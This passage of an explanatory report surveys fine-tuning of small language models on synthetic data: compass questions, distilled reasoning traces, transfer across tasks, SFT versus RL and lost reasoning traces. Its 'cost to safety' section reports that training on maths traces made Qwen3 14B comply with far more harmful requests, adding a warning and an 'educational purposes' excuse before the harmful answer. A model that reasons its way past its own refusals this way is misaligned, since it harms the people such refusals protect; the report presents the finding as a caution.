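A cleaner test would set some templates aside before training and never use them for corrections. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) describes such a test on a different task, where a small model explains the output of software-checking tools in words. For each kind of output, the researchers trained on three templates and tested on a fourth, rotating which one they held out. The share of sound explanations fell from 90.0% with familiar templates to 82.4% with unfamiliar ones, still above the 76.1% of the best prompted language model. So the loss of accuracy on new wording can be moderate when the training set contains several wordings of each kind.

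The finished compass dataset also worked on other models. Llama 3.2 1B went from 21.88% to 100%, Qwen 3.5 0.8B from 13.00% to 100%, and Qwen 3.5 2B from 17.92% to 100%. The method does not depend on anything peculiar to Gemma, but these scores come from the same test that had guided the corrections.

Whether a few thousand examples are enough depends on how future questions will be worded. For questions that followed the training templates, about 4,500 examples were enough, and 960 were nearly enough for four of the six templates. For questions with new vocabulary, the researchers used 107,520. They may not have needed so many, because each sentence appeared with 60 combinations of subject and verb, and their tests had shown that the model handles unfamiliar subjects and verbs well. Keeping one combination per sentence would leave about 1,800 examples, but they did not test a set of that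 size, so it is unclear how many examples new wording requires. The results do suggest that adding a few sentence patterns helps more than adding thousands of examples of the same pattern.

### The comparison with large reasoning models

The large models' scores come from Cohn and Blackwell's 2025 follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited*. OpenAI's o1 scored 92%, DeepSeek's reasoning model 84%, GPT-4.5 83% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%, all without demonstrations. With its 81.16% from the first new-vocabulary dataset, Gemma would have ranked behind the top three.

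Most of o1's mistakes were on the template that asks "In which direction is the road?" It scored 55% on that template, and its overall score implies about 99% on the other five. GPT-4.5 got every road question wrong and every other question right, a pattern so odd that Cohn and Blackwell suspect the benchmark was in its training data. The road question could also mean "Which way does the road run?", and GPT-4.5 answered it that way 91% of the time. Cohn and Blackwell acknowledge the ambiguity but doubt that it explains all the errors.

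If it explains most of them, the fine-tuned model's lead over o1 came largely from learning what the question was supposed to mean. One example in the prompt might have made that clear to o1, but nobody tried it. The large models tested are also old now. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 99 compass questions in *QSTRBench* correctly, although those questions are more formal and test how directions combine.

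### What the model lost

Fine-tuning on such narrow data also affected Gemma's other abilities. Andreakis and colleagues tested the models from the leaving-out experiments on multiple-choice questions:

| Test | Before training | After training | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, everyday physical knowledge | 71.98% | 65.34–70.29% | 50% |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 68.90% | 50.13–61.24% | about 25% |
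| ARC-Challenge, harder school science | 35.24% | 26.96–30.80% | about 25% |

The researchers describe the losses as minor and the scores as far above chance. That is fair for PIQA, but on ARC-Challenge the untrained model was only about ten points above guessing, and training removed four to eight of those points. This loss could be acceptable in a device that only answers questions about directions, but might not be in an assistant that also answers other questions. The researchers did not report scores on these tests for the final model, which was trained on over 20 times as many examples as the one in the first experiment.

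## Which synthetic examples improve multi-step reasoning?

The compass questions required one inference and had one-word answers. A competition maths problem can take dozens of steps, so training examples usually include a reasoning trace written by a stronger model (the teacher). In early 2025, two groups of researchers reported that about 1,000 such examples were enough to make a 32-billion-parameter model good at competition maths. Smaller models have benefited less reliably, and training on some much larger datasets has made good models worse.

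### Making a dataset of reasoning traces

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, documented the whole process. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly maths competitions and exams, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They then cut the collection down to 1,000:

1. Remove duplicates and any question that shares a run of eight words with a test question.
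2. Remove examples with technical errors or bad formatting, which left 51,581.
3. Give the questions to Qwen2.5 7B and 32B and remove those that either model could solve, which left 24,496.
4. Sort the rest by field, such as geometry or quantum theory. Pick a field at random, then a question from it, with a preference for long traces, and repeat.

The final 1,000 examples also include 384 that the researchers had picked earlier from sources they trusted. The first step catches copied test questions but not reworded ones.

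Most projects also use problems with known answers and keep a trace only if its final answer matches, as *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes. This check misses traces that reach the right answer through faulty steps. Muennighoff and colleagues did not require correct answers for most of their examples, and a grading model marked only 53.6% of the final 1,000 correct.

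The answers to the compass questions needed no such check, because a program computed each one from a rule. But someone has to write a rule for each kind of problem, and a program would explain all its answers in the same few sentences. A teacher model can cover any subject it has learned, and its traces contain false starts and corrections, but also mistakes. Rule-generated problems work well with RL fine-tuning, which needs only a final answer that a program can check.

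The number of examples understates the amount of text. The 1,000 examples in *s1* contain 4.7 million tokens, about 12 times as many as all of BANKING77 at 30 tokens per message. Nearly all of these tokens are reasoning, so the final answers contribute very little to the loss.

### A thousand selected traces

Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on their 1,000 examples for five epochs, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on 817 problems selected from tens of millions. They collected reasoning traces from people and several models and kept those with clear steps and frequent self-checks.

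The table shows accuracy in percent. AIME is an American maths competition with 30 problems a year, MATH500 is a set of 500 mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's o1-preview was one of the first reasoning models.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, as tested for *s1* | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
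| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1.1 (same questions, new teacher) | 1,000 | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, as tested for *LIMO* | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B + OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B + NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 |
| o1-preview | – | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

The two groups measured the same untrained model on AIME 2024 and got scores ten points apart, so small differences in that column mean little, but the gains from training are much larger than ten points. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size on 800,000 traces from R1, its own reasoning model. That model scored 49.6% on AIME 2025, and s1.1 scored 50.0%.

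It is less clear how much the selection helped. With 1,000 random examples from the same pool, the model solved 11 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, compared with 15 for the selected examples, and its MATH500 score was only 2.4 points lower. Training on all 59,000 examples gave about the same results as the selected 1,000 but took 56 times as much computation, so selection mainly saved computation in these tests. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) reports that careful selection made little difference for models of this size and that each doubling of the number of examples raised scores by roughly the same amount.

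Changing the teacher had a larger effect. For s1.1, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the questions and replaced Gemini's traces with R1's, which raised the AIME 2025 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Traces from Claude 3.7 gave worse results than R1's.

Ye and colleagues tested the effect of problem difficulty separately. They trained on 500 easy problems from MATH or 500 past AIME problems, using solutions generated by R1 in both cases. Training on the AIME problems raised the AIME 2024 score by 16 points more than training on the easy ones. It also gave the best score on MATH500, so the benefit did not come only from the problems' resemblance to the test. But harder problems also get longer solutions, and this experiment did not separate the effect of difficulty from that of length.

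### Was the ability already there?

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model learned to reason during pretraining, and that the 1,000 examples only activate this ability. Ye and colleagues call this elicitation. On this view, the examples teach the model to work at length, check its steps and start again after a mistake, using mathematics it already knows. After training, the LIMO model wrote things like "Wait, no" and redid its conversion of 24 minutes to hours.

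The high share of wrong answers in the *s1* data fits this view, since a wrong trace can still demonstrate the habit of checking. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), cites a more extreme case in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. A model probably could not learn much mathematics from those ten examples.

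If elicitation is the explanation, the same examples should help less when a model has learned less in pretraining. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 32B, an older model of the same size with less mathematics in its pretraining, on the LIMO data. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and about 60% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model. These are final scores rather than gains, and the older model presumably started lower, but the 817 examples did not make up for its weaker pretraining.

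SFT may add new abilities as well as elicit existing ones. According to Yu and colleagues, several studies that gave models many attempts per problem found that SFT increased the number of problems they could solve in at least one attempt. The amount of data may also matter, because a few hundred traces can teach a habit but contain little new knowledge.

### Small students and strong teachers

Small models usually know less mathematics, so the elicitation view predicts that long traces from a strong teacher will help them less. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that such traces can be worse than simpler ones for training small models. They trained ten models on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH. One comparison was between long traces from QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, and short solutions from Qwen2.5 32B. The other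 was between solutions from ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests for eight of the models.

| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
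| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Short traces were better for students of up to 3 billion parameters, and long ones for students of 7 billion or more. The small teacher was better only for students below 3 billion. Each model answered every question once, and a single AIME problem changes the average by two thirds of a point. Many of the differences are therefore within the noise, and the trend with size is more convincing than any one row.

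Limited knowledge seems to be part of the reason long traces hurt small models. Long traces hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics much less than the general model of the same size. Qwen2.5 3B averaged 45.9% when trained on one long trace for every four short ones, better than with either kind alone.

Traces can also be too short. In *CoT-Valve* (2025), Llama 3.2 1B scored 43.8% after training on school word problems with solutions averaging 116 tokens, 57.0% with solutions averaging 280 tokens and 52.5% with solutions averaging 497.

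Choosing a teacher by its size or scores does not work well for larger students either. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 235 and 671 billion parameters often gave worse results than QwQ 32B. R1 was a poor teacher for Qwen2.5 3B, and Qwen3 4B could be a poor one for Qwen3 14B. Teachers from a distant model family often did worse, but no simple rule based on family or size predicted the best pairing.

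### Nine thousand examples against a hundred thousand

These students had little or no earlier training in long reasoning, but many small models now come with it. *CHIMERA* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied what more data can add to one such model, Qwen3 4B Thinking, which already scored 81.6% on AIME 2024.

Their dataset has 9,225 problems from eight subjects, nearly half of them in mathematics. GPT-5 listed 1,179 topics and wrote PhD-level problems with answers. The researchers kept only the problems that both GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, accepted when checking them. Qwen3 235B Thinking then wrote the traces. The researchers used the traces with correct answers for SFT, then did RL fine-tuning, which also used some problems Qwen3 had failed to solve. The requests to OpenAI's models cost about $2,000.

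Zhu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on three public datasets for comparison. The table shows accuracy in percent, with an average over GPQA Diamond, five maths competitions and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects.

| Training data | Problems | Words per solution | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
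| None | – | – | 65.8 | 81.6 | 61.9 |
| OpenThoughts | 113,957 | 3,937 | 41.9 | 60.5 | 41.2 |
| OpenScience | 315,579 | 1,297 | 53.5 | 61.7 | 43.3 |
| DeepMath | 103,022 | 2,959 | 59.1 | 60.1 | 42.6 |
| CHIMERA, SFT only | 9,225 | 11,121 | 68.8 | 86.5 | 64.8 |
| CHIMERA, SFT and RL | 9,225 | 11,121 | 70.1 | 86.9 | 66.0 |

Training on CHIMERA raised the model's score by 4.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.3 on AIME 2024. Supervised fine-tuning alone accounted for 3.0 and 4.9 of those points, respectively. The changes on AIME 2025 and 2026 were not statistically significant. Training on each of the three larger datasets lowered the model's average score by about 20 points.

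Dataset size, the quality of the problems or their fit to the model could explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues took as many problems from OpenThoughts as CHIMERA has, had CHIMERA's teacher write new solutions, and trained the model on those. It averaged 63.5%, slightly above the untrained model and 22 points above the model trained on the original OpenThoughts. Using CHIMERA's own problems added only another 2.5 points, so the quality of the problems explains about a tenth of the gap between the two datasets. The rest must come from the new solutions, the smaller number of examples or both, since the experiment changed them together.

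Zhu and colleagues put more weight on difficulty. The untrained model could already solve about 88% of the problems in DeepMath and OpenScience, but only 37.5% of those in CHIMERA. Easy problems would explain why the model learned nothing new, but not why its score fell by 20 points. It is more likely that the traces replaced better habits, since the model had already learned to reason at length and the solutions in the three public datasets are only a ninth to a third as long as CHIMERA's. The solutions in NuminaMath, which made Qwen2.5 32B much worse in the *LIMO* experiments, are also short, at about 205 words.

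A shared model family may help too, since CHIMERA's teacher and student are both Qwen3 Thinking models. But a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters also generated the OpenScience solutions, so a shared family alone is not enough. The most plausible explanation is that the traces suit the student, although ruling out dataset size would require a training run with new traces for all 114,000 OpenThoughts problems.

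CHIMERA also offers some evidence against pure elicitation, since training seems to have made the model able to solve some new problems. With eight attempts per question, the share of GPQA Diamond questions it got right at least once rose from 81.5% to 90.7%, a larger gain than with one attempt. GPQA is multiple-choice, so a model that varies its answers more will also guess right more often. But on Humanity's Last Exam, where guessing helps much less, the score with eight attempts also rose more, from 19.5% to 24.0%, compared with a gain of 1.7 points with one.

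The benefit may shrink as models improve. Qwen3.5 4B, a stronger model, gained 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond from SFT on CHIMERA but got slightly worse on three of the seven tests.

### Training on the model's own text

A model's own writing should fit it better than any teacher's. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme form of this idea in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*. They had models without instruction training generate text from an empty prompt, then trained them on about 5 million tokens of it for 40 epochs without checking it for errors.

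Qwen2.5 0.5B soon improved clearly on the GSM8K word problems when trained on text sampled at a high temperature, a setting that makes the output more random. Further training brought its score back towards where it started. Text sampled at lower temperatures gave smaller, steadier gains, but these also faded when the test prompts included demonstrations. Gains on two multiple-choice tests lasted. Training on ordinary text from a public collection did not improve GSM8K scores, so extra training alone did not explain the gains.

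Llama 3.2 1B did not improve at mathematics. That fits the elicitation view, because a model cannot learn new mathematics from its own text. The source of the text also mattered. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, its own text worked best, followed by text from Qwen2.5 7B, then the more capable Qwen3 8B, and finally Llama 3.2 1B.

These results may not apply when a model trains on its own solutions with checked answers, which contain more information than random text because the check removes mistakes. They still suggest that a small model's early gain in mathematics can be temporary, even when the training data matches the model's style.

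### Difficulty, diversity and closeness to the model

The studies that Yu and colleagues review mostly agree that problems the model can already solve are of little use, but they differ on how hard the problems should be. *s1* and *LIMO* favoured the hardest problems available, while other methods remove problems that are too hard for the model being trained. The right difficulty probably depends on that model, as the experiments with small models suggest.

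Training on diverse examples has broad support, but its benefits are modest and depend on the test. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model only on the mathematics in CHIMERA, it did up to two points better on most of the maths competitions and slightly less than one point worse on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. In *s1*, choosing examples for diversity alone left the AIME 2024 score at 26.7%, no higher than before training.

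Several studies find that reasoning traces work better when their style is close to the student model's own. Yu and colleagues cite one in which reasoning that a language model had paraphrased, errors included, could work better than reasoning written by people. Closeness is hard to measure in advance. The average probability the student gives to a text was not a reliable measure in experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues. Qwen2.5 0.5B gave nearly the same average probability to its own high-temperature text and to Llama's, yet only its own text improved its reasoning.

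*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes a more direct test, which is to give the student the first part of a correct trace and measure how often it can finish the solution. If the student cannot finish even from halfway, the trace is probably a poor example for it, even if a strong teacher wrote it.

Yu and colleagues warn that many of these findings are only correlations. Longer traces, for instance, often come from harder problems and different teachers. Someone training a small model would do better to have two or three teachers solve the same few hundred problems, train a separate copy of the model on each teacher's solutions, and compare the copies with the untrained model on held-out problems.

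## Do gains on one reasoning task carry over to others?

In some published experiments, fine-tuning on one reasoning task has raised scores on other tasks by more than 20 points. In others, it has lowered them by as much. The outcome depends on how much the new task differs from the training task, how large the model is and how the training solutions were written. Some researchers think it also depends on whether the training is SFT or reinforcement learning (RL).

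### Three kinds of transfer

Papers use the word "generalisation" for at least three different results:

- **New items.** The test has new questions of the kind the model trained on, such as a compass question with an unfamiliar verb.
- **A related benchmark.** The test needs much the same reasoning, but its questions have another source, wording or level of difficulty. The failure of compass training to help with StepGame belongs here.
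- **Different reasoning.** The model trains on one kind of problem, such as mathematics, and the test is on another, such as programming.

Even very different tests all require the model to finish its answer within a length limit and put it in the required format. A model that learns only this will improve on many tests, so a gain on a test unlike the training task does not always mean better reasoning.

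### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

SFT imitates solutions from elsewhere, whereas RL fine-tuning works with the model's own attempts. In GRPO, the RL method in two of the studies below, the model writes several answers to each question, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each reward with the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s_r$:

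$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one of four answers is right, its $A_i$ is about 1.7 and the others have about −0.6. If all four are wrong, they have the same $A_i$, so the model learns nothing from that question. RL therefore strengthens what the model already does some of the time, which may disturb its other abilities less than training it to imitate unfamiliar text.

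In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and RL on two tasks. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model combines card values to reach a target number, and in V-IRL it navigates streets. They trained under one set of rules and tested under another, for example by changing the values of the face cards. After SFT, the model tended to stick to the training rules. RL did better under the new rules, and also when the images changed. However, the RL runs started from a model that had already gone through SFT, because it needed SFT to produce answers in a stable format, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL.

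In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models that were good at mathematics on other reasoning tasks, such as programming and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Some models' gains carried over and others' did not, and models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did worse than those trained with reinforcement learning (RL). Public models also differ in size, data and starting point, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the gap in models that process images and text to the training data, and proposes filtering the data to narrow it.

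### Longer training changes the result

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, replied that gains from SFT transfer to other kinds of reasoning if the training is long enough, the solutions are good and the model is capable. They pointed out that Chu and colleagues trained without long reasoning traces and that Huan and colleagues trained for only a short time.

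They had Qwen3 32B write reasoning traces for 20,480 maths problems and kept only the traces with correct answers. They then trained base models, which had no instruction training, on these traces for eight epochs. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3 14B in percent, averaged over three runs. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and MMLU-Pro has exam questions from many fields.

| Point in training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
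|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 61.8 |
| A quarter of an epoch | 68.2 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 40.8 |
| One epoch | 90.6 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 71.5 |
| Eight epochs | 95.3 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 74.2 |

After one epoch, the model had improved a lot in mathematics but by only four or five points in programming and on GPQA, and it had got worse at instruction-following. After eight epochs, the gains were 17 points in programming and 22 on GPQA.

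The early dip probably occurred because many answers hit the 32,768-token limit before reaching a conclusion. After a quarter of an epoch, the model's average answer to a GPQA question had grown from about 1,000 tokens to 23,000. The model had learned to write long answers but not yet when to end them. By the end of training, its answers were down to 9,000 tokens.

Training repeatedly on 2,500 examples produced most of the transfer seen with 20,000. Ren and colleagues compared eight epochs on 2,500 examples with one epoch on all 20,000, using the same batch size and number of training steps. The smaller set gave 59.9% on GPQA and 51.7% in programming, compared with 46.8% and 45.4% for the full set. Eight epochs on the full set scored only about three points higher than eight epochs on the smaller one, though that run also used larger batches. For someone with a few thousand traces, repeating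 them is more useful than collecting more and training once.

### The solutions matter too

Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model on NuminaMath's solutions to the same maths problems. NuminaMath is the collection that had made Qwen2.5 32B worse. Its solutions are short and written by people, and some skip steps. The model's programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%, and even its MATH500 score fell three points. Longer training recovered little of the loss. Ren and colleagues attribute the declines to the quality of the solutions, but the solutions also differ from the model's own writing in length and style, so quality may be only part of the reason.

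Their most striking result comes from Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 9 and a target of 24, one solution is 3 × 5 + 9. The game involves no algebra, science or programming, but a reasoning trace for a harder puzzle contains many failed attempts, corrections and checks. After training on 20,000 such traces, Qwen3 14B improved from 41.8% to 53.0% on GPQA, from 37.5% to 43.8% in programming and from 77.8% to 91.5% on MATH500. The model had presumably learned a way of working that also helped with other tasks. InternLM2.5 20B, which is larger but was much weaker at mathematics before training, gained less than one point on either maths test.

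### Do small models benefit?

The evidence is weaker for the model sizes people usually fine-tune. Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3, once on the maths traces and once on only the short explanation and answer from the same solutions. The table shows accuracy in percent before training, after training with the traces, and after training without them.

| Model | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
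|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 58.9 / 56.2 / 59.5 | 9.1 / 7.0 / 8.6 | 14.3 / 9.4 / 27.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 70.8 / 86.2 / 74.3 | 20.6 / 24.4 / 22.0 | 14.6 / 37.9 / 38.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.8 / 90.1 / 77.4 | 29.1 / 31.0 / 31.8 | 37.5 / 48.5 / 45.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 77.8 / 95.1 / 82.4 | 37.5 / 55.1 / 40.3 | 41.8 / 63.3 / 48.3 |

Most of the 4-billion-parameter model's apparent 23-point gain on GPQA probably came from learning to give valid answers. Before training, it scored 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. Training on the short solutions also helped it as much as training on the traces. In programming, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models gained less than four points with either kind of data. Only the 14-billion-parameter model clearly benefited from the traces outside mathematics.

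The smallest model got worse on all three tests after training on traces. Its answers to GPQA questions still averaged about 28,000 tokens. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then used up its remaining space repeating that it would check them. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that short solutions are better for models of up to 3 billion parameters.

The model size at which transfer begins also depends on the traces. When Ren and colleagues used traces from DeepSeek's R1 for the same number of maths problems, Qwen3 8B reached 42.1% in programming and 55.0% on GPQA. The programming score was 11 points higher than with the original traces, a substantial gain where there had been almost no transfer, though they call the difference modest. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B also improved with the original traces, from 7.8% to 43.8% in programming, but its low starting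 score suggests that some of the gain again had to do with format.

### How far does the reply succeed?

Ren and colleagues have shown that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one kind of reasoning can improve another, which contradicts the general claim that SFT gains don't transfer. Their results hold across several model families, and training on programming traces raised Qwen3 14B's score on AIME, a math competition, from 14.7% to 60.3%.

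They did not repeat the test that produced the slogan, which measured whether a model trained on one rule can follow a changed version of it. A model could learn from maths traces to check its work and still apply an old rule to a new card game. They also started with models that had no instruction training. Such models have a lot to gain from any good training and fewer trained behaviours to lose than the chat models most people fine-tune.

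In a direct comparison on the same questions, SFT beat GRPO by 63.3% to 51.2% on GPQA and by 66.0% to 19.7% on AIME 2024. However, the SFT model had learned from the solutions of a strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, while the RL model had learned only from its own attempts. Ren and colleagues also did not equalise total computation, and they do not conclude that SFT is better in general. The comparison suggests that when a good teacher model is available, imitating it can help more than a limited amount of RL.

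### The cost to safety

Training on the maths traces also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested them on 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. Qwen3 14B fully complied with 20.0% of the requests before training and 53.7% afterwards. When it was trained on the same solutions without the traces, it fully complied with 23.3%, so the increase came mostly from the traces rather than the mathematics.

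Before training, the model often refused in a sentence or two. After training with reasoning traces, it would write a warning, then a justification such as "for educational purposes", and then the harmful answer. Ren and colleagues suggest that it had learned to keep looking for a way past obstacles, including its own refusals. A keyword search found such justifications in 67.3% of its answers, up from 6.3% before training. But training without traces also raised that share, to 31.0%, and hardly increased compliance, so the justifications alone do not explain the change. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on reasoning traces should test its refusals again, even if the data contains nothing harmful.

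### Puzzles about invented people

RL may be a better way for very small models to learn from puzzles. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on program-generated questions. One of their four datasets, PhantomWiki, contains descriptions of worlds of 25 fictional people and questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" The prompt includes the descriptions, so the model needs no outside knowledge, but it has to combine facts from several of them.

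After GRPO training on 10,000 of these questions, Qwen3 0.6B improved by 56% to 131%, relative to its starting score, on five sets of questions that draw largely on real facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata. This is transfer to a related benchmark, since both kinds of question require connecting facts across documents, but the invented worlds contain no facts that could help with the real questions. On the two sets where Kabra and colleagues could check intermediate steps, correct intermediate answers appeared more often in the model's reasoning as training went on. Where real questions were available, RL on them still worked better.

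One study compared RL with SFT using GSM-∞, a program that generates arithmetic word problems with correct worked solutions. It tested the models on new GSM-∞ problems and on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from about two Wikipedia paragraphs. Scores are in percent.

| Model | Training | GSM-∞ (accuracy) | HotpotQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | none | 2.4 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | SFT | 77.4 | 40.0 |
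| Qwen3 0.6B | RL | 64.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | none | 13.5 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | SFT | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | RL | 85.3 | 66.6 |

SFT and RL both worked very well on new problems of the same kind, and SFT worked better for the smaller model. On HotpotQA, only RL gave clear gains. Kabra and colleagues conclude that SFT failed to transfer, although the smaller model gained four points from it. With 500 test questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so SFT may have had a small benefit.

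Some of RL's gain may also come from learning the answer format. Kabra and colleagues tested this by running RL that rewarded only putting the answer between the right markers. This raised Qwen3 1.7B from 59% to 64% on HotpotQA, more than half of its gain from RL on the arithmetic problems, and Qwen2.5 1.5B from 2% to 43%. Qwen3 0.6B gained only two points from the format training, so its 12-point gain from RL on arithmetic is the best evidence that the arithmetic training taught a more general skill.

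Either the training method or the text of the solutions could explain the difference in this experiment. A program wrote the GSM-∞ solutions from templates, so they contain none of the false starts and corrections found in the Countdown traces. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on the Countdown traces, its MATH500 score rose from 70.8% to 83.8%, so SFT on puzzles can transfer. Training Qwen3 1.7B on the same traces lowered its score by about two points. RL on puzzles therefore looks most useful for models that are too small to benefit from a teacher's long traces.

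### Altered arithmetic

Sometimes SFT does not even help much with new items. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes sums from GSM8K and changes the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. Under one rule, the answer to 123 + 10 is −133. Another swaps two digits, such as 1 and 2, in the question and again in the result. The model has to work out the rule from solved examples. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answered 29.1% correctly with eight examples in the prompt and 38.7% with 512. Ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer about 20% of the time.

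O'Brien and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 7B with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory, on 2,500 sets of eight examples for each rule. On the training items, the fine-tuned model scored up to 60.6 points higher than the Instruct model. On new items under the same rules, most of the gains were far smaller, and accuracy fell by 21.4 points for swapping digits and 14.3 for rotating them. The exception was the rule that makes the answer negative, where accuracy rose by 55.1 points.

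O'Brien and colleagues also left one rule at a time out of training and tested the model on it. Accuracy again rose for the negative answers, by 31.3 points, but it hardly changed for the rule that takes remainders and fell by 25.5 points for the rule that swaps digits. Training on a single rule made the model worse at all the others. They conclude that SFT taught superficial patterns instead of a general ability to infer rules.

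The size of the failure is less certain. The trained model started from the base version but was compared with the Instruct version, so some of the losses may come from the missing instruction training. On the rotation rule, ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer 65% of the time, so a model can lose points by trying to apply the rule and making mistakes. The training sets also came from a single random seed, which controls details such as which digits to swap. If training covered only a few such details, the model had little reason to learn the general rule. Making an answer negative has no details to vary, which could be why it carried over so well.

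### Losing the reasoning trace

Fine-tuning can also remove a habit that the model needs for other tasks. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) trained four reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions for three epochs. The training answers included short explanations but no reasoning traces, as is common in data that companies already have.

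Reasoning models normally write a trace in a marked block before the answer. If that block is empty in the training data, SFT makes the model more likely to close it immediately, and nothing in the training loss limits this to chemistry. After training, Qwen3 8B and Nemotron 7B no longer produced any complete traces for chemistry questions, but their accuracy on those questions had risen to between 50% and 57%. Judged by chemistry accuracy alone, the training would have looked successful.

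On the GSM8K word problems, Qwen3 8B still wrote a complete trace for 60% of the questions, and its accuracy fell to 80%. When it wrote a complete trace, it was right 98% of the time. That works out to only about 53% accuracy on the questions where the trace was missing or broken. The model might be more likely to omit or break the trace on harder questions, but the most plausible explanation is that it could still reason and often didn't. Nemotron 7B kept nearly all its traces on GSM8K, so the loss of traces does not always carry over to other tasks.

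The layout of the training data made a large difference. A version of Llama 8B trained on R1's traces kept complete traces for all GSM8K questions when the training data had empty blocks, but for only 58% when the blocks were left out. For Qwen3 8B, leaving them out was safer. The default layout was the worse choice for three of the four models.

A simple remedy is to include the empty block but mask it, so that training does not teach the model to skip its reasoning. With this change, Qwen3 8B and Nemotron 7B kept most of their traces in mathematics and programming. Qwen3 8B's accuracy in chemistry peaked at 44% to 47%, compared with 55% when a teacher model, GPT-5 mini, wrote traces for the training data. Olmo 3 7B, however, produced complete traces on only 22% of GSM8K questions after training on teacher traces, compared with 69% with the masked block.

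Training on narrow classification data can cause a similar problem. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports that training only on sorting messages by intent made a model answer "yes" too often to yes/no questions. Its accuracy on JevBench, a broader set of decisions, fell from 81.4% to 74.9%. Adding a balanced set of reasoning examples to the training data removed the bias. A bank that wants one model to sort messages and check whether a customer qualifies for an account should therefore train it on both tasks.

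### Very small models

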